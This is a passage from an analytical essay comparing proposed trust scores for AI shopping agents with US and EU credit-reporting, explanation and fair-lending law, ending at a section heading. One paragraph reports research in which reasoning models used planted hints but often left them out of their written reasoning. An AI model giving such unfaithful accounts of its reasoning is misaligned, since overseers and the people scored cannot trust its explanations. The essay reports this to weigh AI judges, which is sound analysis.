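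Identity checks and consistent labels are sensible responses to automated filing. The requirement to dispute first is more questionable. The National Consumer Law Center says it isn't in the law that created the complaint system. Many complaints also aren't about errors. In 2025, more than 15,000 came from people who were having trouble submitting a dispute or getting information about one by phone.

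Such a rule also depends on the bureaus' records of past disputes. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people who complained about errors or investigations said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was roughly the same as the consumers' own. Some consumers may have been wrong or lying, but Equifax's failure to find a dispute is weak evidence that it never happened, because the consent order found that Equifax had to piece together its records of old disputes from several systems. The order now requires Equifax to give people proof of receipt and a copy of what they submitted, which would let them prove that they had filed a dispute.

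### Who would have to prove what about an agent

The FCRA's best rule for agents may be that an entry must be removed if nobody can verify it. Under this rule, a mistaken rating on ERC-8004 would stop counting if the reviewer had lost their account key and couldn't confirm the rating.

The rule could also remove accurate reports, because websites gain little from answering questions about an agent they blocked weeks ago and may have deleted the relevant logs. A dishonest operator could automatically dispute every bad report and win whenever a website didn't respond. This is the same tactic used in credit repair, but automation would make it even cheaper. Scorers could prevent much of this by requiring websites to attach evidence when they first report an incident. Some websites would then stop reporting, so scorers would miss some real misconduct, but they could decide most disputes without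 contacting the website again.

A scorer that asks the website whether its report was right would repeat the weakness of e-OSCAR. If the website had mistaken a stranger's scraper for the headphones agent, it would find the agent's name next to the scraper's requests in its log and confirm the report. The scorer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the original mistake, such as a cryptographic signature or the network address the requests came from.

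Equifax's new duty to monitor furnishers would suit agent scoring well. If operators repeatedly dispute a website's reports and the evidence supports the operators, the scorer can give that website's reports less weight. A website that confirms most of its disputed reports isn't necessarily trustworthy, because it could confirm them all without investigating.

Sometimes the scorer also supplies the evidence behind the score. Cloudflare attributed the disguised traffic to Perplexity, and the Trust Authority in Sharif's draft may run the identity check that an impostor fails. In these cases the scorer has no separate furnisher to defer to, but it has to judge its own work. A second review by the same staff or software may not be much of a safeguard.

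### Getting the correction to the shops

Credit law relies on the borrower to name the lenders that saw the error. An operator usually couldn't do this, because a shop that refuses an agent doesn't say whose score it used. If the scorer kept a record of which shops had requested the score, it could easily notify them all of the correction without waiting for the operator to ask.

Short expiry times would help too. If shops followed Hood's 30-second limit for purchases, a corrected score would reach each shop at the agent's next order. An old score could still do damage if a shop had used it to put the agent on its own blocklist, because the shop would then have no reason to request the new one.

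The false report might also have spread to other scorers. The FCRA requires the national bureaus to run an automated system that lets a furnisher report a correction to all of them. None of the five agent-scoring designs documents anything similar. A report could also return, as a sold debt does, if a website passed it to a security company that sent it to the scorer again. A permanent identifier for each incident would make such copies easier to catch.

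The right to add a statement would be almost useless at checkout, because the headphones shop's software reads only the score, whereas a person at a bank can read 100 words about a disputed debt. To help, the dispute would have to change the score or come with a signal the software could act on.

### Thirty days and five minutes

The FCRA's dispute section does not require a bureau to remove an entry while it investigates. Under the same rule, a trust score that refreshes every five minutes could include a false report in all 8,640 refreshes during a 30-day investigation. Under Sharif's draft, an agent penalised for an impostor's failed check could regain its spending limit after 14 days, so a dispute that took the full 30 days might end more than two weeks too late to help.

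Cutting the deadline to five minutes wouldn't solve this. Software can recalculate a score almost instantly, but finding out who sent a batch of requests may require a website to search its logs and a cloud company to identify a customer. A scorer with five minutes would have to accept the first answer it got. It would be more useful to settle how the disputed entry should count during the investigation, because that temporary decision can be made quickly.

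### What signed logs could settle

Agents do have one advantage over borrowers. If an agent signs each request with a private key, a website can keep the request, and anyone with the matching public key can check it later. A website that accused the headphones agent of placing a fraudulent order could produce the signed order. Neither side could alter it unnoticed, and software could check thousands of such disputes for very little money. Sheppard's student loan had no such signed record, so the bureaus had to choose between her papers and the furnisher's answer.

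A valid signature is strong evidence that someone with the agent's key sent the request, though that person may have stolen the key. A missing signature doesn't prove that the operator didn't send the request, because an operator that wanted to evade a block would leave it off. Signed requests therefore wouldn't have settled who sent the disguised traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity. An operator's own logs can't prove its innocence either, since it could delete incriminating entries.

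Logs also can't establish what counts as misconduct, which was the other issue in Perplexity's dispute with Cloudflare. If a traveller complains that the agent bought the wrong headphones, the log can prove what the agent ordered, but whether that was a reasonable reading of "good ones for flying, not too expensive" is a matter of judgement.

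## What must an explanation say, and does it help?

The operator of the headphones agent would need a notice to start a dispute. A good one might read: "We refused this order because of a score from Company X. The score was low because a website reported scraping on October 3. Without that report, the score would have been 0.62, and we would have accepted the order."

From the scorer's name, the operator learns where to complain, and from the reason, what to check. The last sentence helps it decide whether a correction is worth pursuing. That sentence is also the hardest to write, because it depends on both the shop's minimum score and how the score works. The shop doesn't know how the score works, and the scorer may not know the shop's minimum.

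### What American lenders have to disclose

The FCRA notice mainly tells people that a company used a report about them. According to guidance from the Federal Reserve, a lender must give the credit bureau's name and contact details and mention the right to a free copy of the report. It must also say that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it. If the lender used a credit score, the notice includes the score, the range of possible scores and usually up to four key factors that lowered the score.

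The Act defines a credit score as a score that lenders use to predict behaviour such as default. A score used to decide which shopping agents to admit would rarely fit that definition, so a notice about it could name the scorer without giving the score or the reasons for it.

Under ECOA, a lender that refuses credit normally has 30 days to give the applicant its reasons or explain how to ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so by that standard "your agent scored below 0.5" would not be enough.

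The CFPB's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". By that standard, "transaction history" would be an acceptable reason for an agent's low score, even though the operator couldn't tell from it whether the agent had made too few purchases or had someone else's fraud recorded against it.

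Neither law requires a lender to say what would have changed the result. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado's new law on automated decisions will make banks show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. Customers could then find a false entry, but they might still not know how much it affected the decision.

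### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

Modern credit models can combine hundreds of inputs, which makes it hard to name the few that led to a refusal. The CFPB addressed this in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), made no exception for complex models. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that lenders were not to use an algorithm so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons.

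The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), barred lenders from relying on the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms if none of those reasons was the real one. It also called for more detail about unusual data. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business.

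Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular contradicted the law and created uncertainty. They have a point about the extra detail, which is hard to reconcile with the commentary's statement that lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted. But the demand for accuracy was not new.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency described the guidance as non-binding and the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". It wanted to reduce compliance burdens and enforcement, and did not specifically criticize either circular.

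The underlying regulation still requires specific and accurate reasons. Its commentary warns lenders not to tick the closest item on a form when it isn't the factor they used. A lender that considers only references from banks, for example, must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". This passage was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the amendments that took effect in July 2026, and none of them concerns the duty to give reasons. A lender therefore can't excuse a false reason by saying its model is complex, but it is less clear than it was in 2023 how much detail a true reason needs. Consumer lawyers can still cite the withdrawn documents in court, and the National Consumer Law Center has published advice on how to do so.

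### Adverse compared with what?

The FCRA requires a notice only after an adverse action. A refusal caused by the score plainly counts, but whether a price is high depends on what it is compared with. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court had to decide what to compare a car insurance price with.

One of the customers in the case, Ajene Edo, had applied to the insurer GEICO. His credit score was too low for GEICO's cheapest policy, so GEICO offered him a standard one. GEICO had checked what it would have offered him with a neutral score, one that neither helped nor hurt him. The offer would have been the same, so GEICO sent no notice. Edo argued that he should have received a notice because a better score would have meant a lower price.

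The Court sided with GEICO. For a new customer, it compared the actual price with the price the insurer would have charged without considering the credit report. The Court reasoned that people would start to ignore the notices if everyone with less than the best possible score received one. Once someone is a customer, the comparison is with what they paid before.

*Safeco* interprets the FCRA's rules on insurance and doesn't bind most agent scorers, but any law that requires notices would also have to choose a comparison. Suppose a new agent starts with a score of 0.45, in the middle of the range Hood suggests, and a shop's minimum is 0.5. The score is neutral in that it reflects no bad conduct, but the Court's approach would compare the refusal with how the shop would have treated an agent with no score. If the shop usually admits unscored agents, the score caused the refusal and the operator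 should get a notice, but no notice is due if the shop turns them all away. A shop could therefore avoid sending notices about new agents by refusing all unscored ones.

The Court's comparison for new customers would also miss an error that makes a good agent look average. Suppose a shop charges a $2 verification fee to every agent except those with a score above 0.7, and a false report lowers an agent's score from 0.8 to 0.5. The agent now has to pay the fee at every shop with this policy, but so does an agent with no score, so a shop it has never used before wouldn't have to send it a notice.

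A comparison with past treatment would catch this at any shop where the agent used to pay nothing. It would also produce one notice when the fee changed, rather than one for each of thousands of orders. It wouldn't help an agent whose record was wrong from the start. Congress's rule on loan pricing is a better model for that case. A lender must generally tell someone when it uses a credit report to offer them materially worse terms than a substantial proportion of its customers get. Under a similar rule, an agent charged $2 when most agents paid no fee would get a notice, even on its first visit.

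### The EU judgment on explanations

The EU's Court of Justice requires more from an explanation than American law does. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an Austrian court had already found Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK inadequate. A court in Vienna then asked the EU court what an adequate explanation would contain.

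The EU court ruled on February 27, 2025 that the firm had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she had to understand the decision well enough to challenge it. The court also suggested, but did not require in every case, that a firm tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This comes closest to the last sentence of the headphones notice.

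A firm can't refuse to explain just because its method is a trade secret. If it thinks an explanation would reveal the secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't create a general exception to the right of access for trade secrets either.

The right to an explanation depends on a significant effect. The Vienna court had asked what an explanation must contain and did not ask how serious a refusal has to be. Still, the low price of CK's contract may encourage someone whose agent can't buy headphones.

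Credit applicants gained an additional right on November 20, 2026, when the EU's revised consumer credit rules began to apply. According to SmarterArticles, the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, while the new right applies whenever an assessment of someone's creditworthiness involves automated processing. Suppose the traveller's agent had applied to pay for the headphones in instalments, and the lender had used the agent's score to judge whether the traveller would repay. The traveller could ask for an explanation and a review even if a member of staff had made the final decision.

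### When the listed reasons are the wrong ones

A scorer can give reasons that look correct and still mislead the operator. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it publishes its whole scoring formula. AgentAudit is a research tool for testing agents in simulated settings such as banking and travel booking, not a service for shops. It reads the log of a completed task, rates ten components from 0 to 100, and uses their weighted sum as the overall score.

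The formula has one exception. A score of 29.9 or less for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity caps the overall score at 30. Tool faithfulness means the agent accurately reported what its tools returned. Execution integrity means it followed the expected steps without unnecessary detours.

The table shows how this might work for one agent. The weights are the paper's defaults, but the component scores are invented. "Points lost" is the component's weight multiplied by how far its score falls below 100.

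| Component | Weight | Invented score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool correctness | 0.15 | 60 | 6.00 |
| Instruction integrity | 0.15 | 64 | 5.40 |
| Planner | 0.10 | 50 | 5.00 |
| Tool selection | 0.10 | 55 | 4.50 |
| Execution integrity | 0.06 | 28 | 4.32 |
| Tool invocation | 0.10 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Memory | 0.08 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Tool faithfulness | 0.08 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Security | 0.08 | 90 | 0.80 |
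| Alignment | 0.10 | 95 | 0.50 |

The agent loses 29.12 points, which would leave it with 70.88. But its execution integrity is below 29.9, so its overall score is 30. A shop with a minimum of 50 refuses it.

A scorer that lists the four components with the most points lost will name tool correctness, instruction integrity, planner, and tool selection. If the operator raises all four to 100, the weighted sum rises to 91.78, but a cap keeps the overall score at 30. Execution integrity, which alone triggers the cap, ranks fifth and so isn't listed. Raising it from 28 to 30 would add only 0.12 to the weighted sum, but it would remove the cap and the agent would score 71.

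The scorer could avoid this mistake by recalculating the overall score with each component improved in turn. Only improving execution integrity would raise the score, so it would top the list. But this method fails if security is also below 29.9, because fixing either component alone leaves the cap in place. The scorer would then have to test both improvements together, or report that two components had triggered the cap. The commentary on ECOA takes the simpler approach. When a lender's system automatically refuses anyone with a certain mark on their record, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name that mark.

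The same problem may affect the paper's actual results. Nag and colleagues tested five AI models on nine tasks each, and five of the 45 scores are exactly 30, which they say means the cap applied. They report a main cause of failure for each of these five. In three cases it is alignment, planner or tool invocation, none of which can trigger the cap. These diagnoses may still be right about why the agent failed, since a bad plan can lead to erratic steps, but they don't explain why the score was 30.

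The cap is also odd. The paper gives execution integrity the lowest weight on the grounds that a departure from the expected steps, such as checking the weather before booking a flight, is a sign of poor quality but not necessarily an error. Yet a low enough score for such departures can hurt an agent more than any other weakness. An operator who knew about the cap could argue that it was unreasonable, but one who received the four listed reasons wouldn't know it existed.

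### Do explanations help?

The best evidence that information about a score changes behaviour comes from an experiment by the economists Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman. Among more than 400,000 student loan borrowers in the US, some received messages saying they could view their FICO score. These borrowers later made fewer late payments and their scores rose, though the average effect was small. A survey found that they were also less likely to overestimate their scores.

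The experiment shows that seeing a number can prompt people to pay on time. It didn't test whether reasons help people find and correct errors, which an operator with a wrong score needs to do. Showing an operator that its well-behaved agent scores 0.31 would at least reveal the problem, but it would give the operator nothing to improve.

FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, and Stanford researchers tested software that explains credit models. Some tools reliably identified the inputs that had most influenced a model's predictions, but none was best at every task, and the results depended partly on how people used the tools. Lenders can therefore often get usable reasons from a complex model, but they need to choose the tool carefully and check its output.

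An explanation can also describe a model perfectly without revealing an error in its inputs. Many tools start from an average score and divide the difference between it and the agent's score among the inputs. If the average is 0.60, a tool might attribute a loss of 0.31 to the report of scraping and a gain of 0.02 to the agent's payment history, which gives the agent's score of 0.31. That explains the arithmetic but can't show that the scraper belonged to someone else. SmarterArticles describes 2026 work by researchers in Germany who concluded, on mathematical grounds, that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to tell whether a decision about them was wrong.

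Some scorers use AI models as judges, as AgentAudit does for several of its components. A judge model can easily write a paragraph to justify its rating, but the paragraph may leave out what actually influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a scorer would have to test its own judge before presenting the judge's account as the reason for a score.

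An operator can check a claim about an event more easily than a claim about a model. An operator told "Behavioural consistency: 60" has nothing to look up. One told "Example.com reported 4,000 requests in one minute from this address on October 3" can search its logs to find out whether the agent was running at the time. The scorer can give this second kind of reason without explanation software, as long as it kept the report.

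### Would reasons help fraudsters?

Scorers have a serious objection to giving detailed reasons, because dishonest operators can use them too. An operator who learns the exact threshold for an alarm can stay just below it. For example, anyone who has read Sharif's 85% rule on probing knows that an agent with a $1,000 limit can place orders of $840 without triggering it.

Not all reasons carry this risk. If a scorer tells an operator that its agent doesn't sign its requests, the obvious way to raise the score is to sign them, which makes the agent easier to hold to account. Telling the operator about one website's report doesn't reveal how the scorer weighs such reports. The risk is greatest for thresholds and detection methods, because a fraudster who knows them can avoid detection without behaving any better.

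In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the FinRegLab AI Conference*, Chopra said the case for keeping credit scores secret was getting weaker. He suggested that regulators and companies develop an open-source scoring model whose main inputs anyone could see. The case for secrecy is stronger for AI agents' trust scores, because a fraudster can register many agents and see which ones get caught.

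One compromise is to give reasons only to the agent's owner, as Sharif does with the five dimension values. But the draft lists account holders who manipulate their agents' scores among its threats, and these account holders are owners. Owner-only access also leaves out the user, who may be the only person who knows that a disputed order was genuine.

Another option is to give the reason, such as "too many large orders in a short time", but not the threshold. This makes evasion harder, but an honest operator can't tell whether to cut its large orders by a tenth or by half. A fraudster with enough spare agents could still work out the threshold. They could find a limit between 1 and 1,000 requests a minute in ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and discarding the half that can't contain the limit.

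The scorer could also keep its methods from the operator but show everything to an independent reviewer. The EU court's procedure for trade secrets works similarly. The reviewer could recalculate a score without the disputed report, or notice that a cap had decided the result. In the Perplexity dispute, a reviewer could have examined the fingerprint Cloudflare used to attribute the disguised traffic, without Cloudflare having to publish it.

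This protects the scorer's methods best, but the operator has to rely on someone else to spot the flaw. Perplexity might have recognised traffic from BrowserBase that the reviewer did not. The reviewer could reduce this problem by showing the operator the individual requests, but not the method that linked them to its agent. But even a list of requests can help a fraudster, because it reveals which ones the scorer missed.

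## Do scores disadvantage some groups, and which operators and users would lose?

A scorer can apply the same formula to every agent and still give one group's honest agents worse scores than another's. Research on credit scores suggests three possible causes.

One reason a group may score lower is a real difference in the outcome that the score predicts. If payments from new operators fail more often, an accurate score will rate new operators lower on average, which will hurt the honest ones.

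Bias in the data or the variables can also disadvantage a group. GAO cites a study of a health score that rated Black patients lower than white patients with the same medical needs, which made the Black patients seem to need less extra care. The score predicted medical costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

Third, noise puts honest agents with few past orders at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally honest agents each have a 2% chance of failure on any payment, and a shop refuses agents with a failure rate above 4%. An agent with 10,000 past orders will have about 200 failures and is almost certain to pass. An agent with 20 past orders exceeds the limit with a single failure, because one in 20 is 5%, so it has about a 33% chance of being refused. Noise also helps some bad agents. An agent whose payments fail 10% of the time still has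 a 12% chance of a clean record after 20 orders.

A right to dispute entries does not reduce the noise in a score. If all 20 of the small agent's records are true, as they may be, its operator has nothing to correct.

### What the credit studies found

In 2003 Congress told the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affects different groups. The resulting *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) linked credit files to demographic records from the Social Security Administration and examined three scoring models, including one built by Federal Reserve economists. KDnuggets' *Patterns in credit payment histories* (2007) says the report found that Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average, but that the scores predicted late payment well and the models were not biased against any group. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Fed Finds No Race Bias in Credit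 Scoring* (2007), insurers welcomed the report as support for their own use of credit scores, although it covered only lending.

The Federal Reserve did find that one group, recent immigrants, had somewhat lower scores than its repayment record justified. Their short credit histories made them look like young borrowers, who repay less reliably. An experienced company that has just launched its first agent could have the same problem.

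The study is good evidence about whether the models predicted repayment, but it can't show why some groups repay less often. If lenders had charged a group more in the past, more of its members would have fallen behind on payments, and an unbiased model would correctly predict that they would fall behind again.

*Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster and three co-authors, compares how traditional and machine-learning models predict default using the same US mortgage data. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated lending market, the machine-learning models widened the differences in interest rates between groups and within them. This was mostly because they could fit more complicated patterns, and less because they could infer a borrower's race from other data. Because the interest rates were simulated,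 the study doesn't show what lenders who adopted machine learning actually charged.

The most useful study for agent scoring is Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), which used TransUnion credit records for 50 million anonymised people from 2009 to 2017. A lender has the same problem as the headphones shop, because it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Most rejected mortgage applicants had other debts, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years.

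The study measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

To test whether the scoring model was at fault, Blattner and Nelson built their own models with up to 219 variables. They trained separate models for each group, then tried giving the smaller groups more weight. Neither change narrowed the accuracy gap much. The contents of people's files mattered far more. AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Differences in the number of accounts,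 the types of loan and past defaults explained 46% to 53% of the gap.

The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some groups have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to foresee. They also tested whether the bureaus were missing relevant debts, but adding records of payday loans didn't help. Similarly, more data about thin-file agents might not produce better scores.

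In a simulated mortgage market, making scores equally precise for minority and non-minority applicants would cut the difference in their approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have approved on commercial grounds alone. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Blattner and Nelson had to infer minority status from names and addresses. Still, the results are a strong reason to doubt that a better formula will help an agent with only 20 orders on its record.

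### Thin files and the presumption of creditworthiness

In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 26 million American adults had no credit record. This became the standard figure, but in June 2025 the CFPB published a correction that sharply lowered it. A larger number of adults have a record but no score, because their credit history is too short or too old. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, cites the corrected estimates when it says that more than 32 million adults have no score. It also says that more than a quarter of Black and Latino adults and nearly half of people in low-income neighbourhoods are unscored. Those shares closely match the CFPB's 2015 estimates, so the correction may have lowered them too.

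An unscored person needs credit to build a credit history, but usually needs that history to get credit. Some people get round this by getting a student card, paying a deposit as large as their credit limit, or having a relative add them to an existing account. The article argues that lenders in effect already presume these people creditworthy, and that the law should extend the presumption to everyone. Lenders would offer unscored people their first loan on terms like those for people with very good scores. Alternatively, Congress could ban lenders from refusing people only because they have no score.

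The argument is partly about efficiency, because many unscored people would repay and lenders that refuse them lose good customers. Expensive loans are also harder to repay, so harsh terms can cause the defaults that seem to justify them.

A lender would reply that it can't tell which unscored people will repay. Suppose it lends $1,000 each to 100 of them at 10% interest, and 15 repay nothing. It earns $8,500 in interest from the other 85 and loses $15,000, so it is $6,500 worse off even though most of its customers were reliable. If it is the only lender with terms this generous, it may also attract people whom other lenders have good reason to refuse. A law that bound all lenders would reduce this second problem, but other borrowers would probably pay for the losses through higher rates.

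The lender could start with loans of $100. The same defaults would then cost it $650, and it would know which 85 people had repaid. If each of them later took and repaid a $1,000 loan, it would earn $8,500. But rival lenders can also see the new credit histories and may win these customers over, so no single lender has much reason to pay for the experiment.

I find the case for the presumption strongest for small first loans.

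A borrower who defaults on $100 can't come back the next day under a new name, so the lender risks that amount only once per person.

### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

An agent's operator can often come back under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers repeatedly meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and everyone can see the history attached to a name. If names are permanent, people can punish a cheat at every later meeting, which gives everyone a reason to be honest. But when people can get new names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so treating newcomers as well as those with a good history would encourage cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better than one in which newcomers put up with bad treatment at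 first.

Suppose an operator makes $10 on each honest order and could make $100 by cheating once, after which no shop accepts that name. If shops trust new names immediately, cheating every time pays ten times as much as honesty. If a new agent instead earns nothing on its first ten orders, a cheat gains $90 over an honest order but then gives up $100 while its next name earns trust, so cheating no longer pays. An honest newcomer also gives up $100. If a cheat could make $1,000, the unpaid period would have to last about 100 orders.

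Neutral starting scores and waiting periods are dues of this kind, so they aren't necessarily mistakes by the scorer. An operator who appeals one has to argue that it is longer or harsher than necessary.

Registering a name on ERC-8004 costs very little. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that operators registered nearly half of Ethereum's 32,343 agents in batches, with up to 182 in a single transaction. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains studied. If a scorer discards suspicious reviews, many established agents are left with none and become newcomers again.

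Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to reduce the dues newcomers face. One is to charge an entry fee for each new name, which is hardest on operators with little money. The other is to let each person obtain only one name, which an intermediary can issue without learning whose it is. Experian also makes names harder to replace by linking an agent to a verified consumer, but it learns who that person is.

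Presuming that a new agent is trustworthy is much safer when its operator is verified than when any new name qualifies. A presumption limited to verified operators helps an established company with a new product, but not an honest person who can't pass the identity check.

### Which operators and users would probably lose

The studies of unequal effects are about people's credit, so what follows is inference from how agent scores work, not measurement.

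New and small operators have the shortest records, so errors hurt them more. One false report of a failed payment adds five percentage points to the failure rate of an agent with 20 orders, but only a hundredth of a point for an agent with 10,000. A small operator is also less likely to have staff who can find the error and dispute it.

Operators that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may lose points in two ways. Hood's draft counts technical evidence of what software an agent runs, and a large AI company can probably supply this more easily than someone with a modified model on a rented server. Fraudsters may also prefer models that no provider can cut off. If so, a scorer could find that agents with open-weight models misbehave more often on average and mark them all down. The scorer should at least check whether the choice of model still predicts misconduct after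 accounting for the agent's own record.

An operator on shared hosting may lose points for its neighbours' conduct, because a scorer may judge traffic partly by network address. Foreign operators may have company records or identity documents that a scorer can't verify, much as immigrants arrive without a usable credit history. These disadvantages can add up. A student in Nairobi who runs a downloaded model on a shared server might lose points for being new, for the model, for the address and for the missing documents. The scorer would be counting its lack of information about her four times.

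Refusals could harm disabled people more than others, even if shops refused everyone's agents at the same rate. A blind shopper may rely on an agent because a shop's buttons have no labels that a screen reader can read aloud. If the shop refuses the agent, a sighted customer can place the order by hand, but a blind customer may not be able to. Systems that detect unusual browsing could also refuse disabled people's agents more often, for example if a user pauses for a long time or takes over with assistive software.

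A scorer could measure the effect on small operators from its own records, if some shops accepted a sample of low-scoring agents and reported how the orders turned out. Measuring the effect on disabled people is harder because a scorer usually doesn't know who they are, and many would object if it tried to find out. Researchers could instead recruit disabled and non-disabled volunteers, have them place the same orders through the same agents, and compare the refusals.

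### What the law says about unequal effects

Disparate impact means that a neutral rule has a much worse effect on a protected group without adequate justification. Regulation B recognised such claims against lenders from 1977. Its commentary gave the example of a minimum income requirement for a loan, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable link to creditworthiness.

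The CFPB proposed to remove this "effects test" in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments. It adopted the proposal unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22. Under the amended regulation, in effect since July 21, 2026, ECOA doesn't provide for the effects test. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

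The main legal argument is about ECOA's wording. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), points out that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. It has no phrase like "otherwise adversely affect", which the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed claims about effects under other laws. However, a 1976 Senate report says that courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices, and the Office of Legal Counsel advised informally in 2018 that reading ECOA to cover effects was reasonable. At that time courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but they now look for the best reading.

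Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. Fair-housing groups and two firms filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, which expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29, as their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

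Even the old test was poorly suited to noisy scores. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2026) argues that enforcement focused on unequal approval rates and interest rates and neglected unequal accuracy. A lender could approve the same share of applicants from two groups while choosing almost at random within one of them, and comparing approval rates would not reveal the problem.

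Operators as such are not a protected group. ECOA's list covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of certain consumer rights, but not being new, being small or using an open-weight model. A foreign operator might point to national origin, but a rule about where a company has its servers differs from one about where a person comes from. Law on unfair business practices doesn't require a protected group, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes how regulators have tried to use it against algorithmic discrimination. An operator would still depend on a regulator to bring the case under the FTC Act.

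The people behind the agents may have better claims. Whether an unequal effect is enough depends on what the agent was trying to do.

| The agent's task | Main federal law | Is an unequal effect enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow money to buy goods | ECOA | Not under the current Regulation B; the lawsuits contest this |
| Rent a flat or apply for a mortgage | Fair Housing Act | Yes, if the landlord or lender can't justify the rule |
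| Apply for a job | Employment discrimination laws | Yes, if the employer can't justify the rule, though the Justice Department has raised constitutional doubts |
| Buy headphones outright | Americans with Disabilities Act | Possibly, but only for disability |

State laws may go further than federal law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the change to ECOA leaves state bans on disparate impact in place, and singles out New Jersey's.

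ECOA's list also omits disability, although the Act would protect someone from a lender that deliberately marked them down for living on disability benefits. For ordinary purchases, the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts criteria that tend to screen out disabled customers, unless the business needs those criteria. Courts disagree about whether this applies to shops that exist only online. A shop would argue that it needs trust scores to stop fraud, but that argument would be weaker if the shop gave a blind customer no other way to place the order.

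Few of these claims would succeed unless someone checked the scores for unequal effects. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fair Lending Model* that government supervision had played a unique role in getting lenders to adopt fair-lending practices. Bank supervisors can examine a lender's models before anyone complains. A company that scores agents only for shops generally has no such supervisor, and a customer who sees one failed order can't tell whether it is part of a pattern.

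## When does a score stop measuring trustworthiness?

A score can mislead even if every entry behind it is true and the formula worked well when the scorer built it. Proxy drift is the weakening over time of the link between what a score measures and the trustworthiness it stands for. It has four main causes:

- Operators raise their scores without becoming more reliable.
- Shops and other relying parties change their own behaviour because they have the score.
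- Someone uses the score for a purpose it wasn't built for.
- The agent changes while its name and score stay the same.

Lenders have decades of experience with gaming, over-reliance and misuse, but less with sudden change, which is probably the largest cause of drift in agent scores.

### Renting a good record

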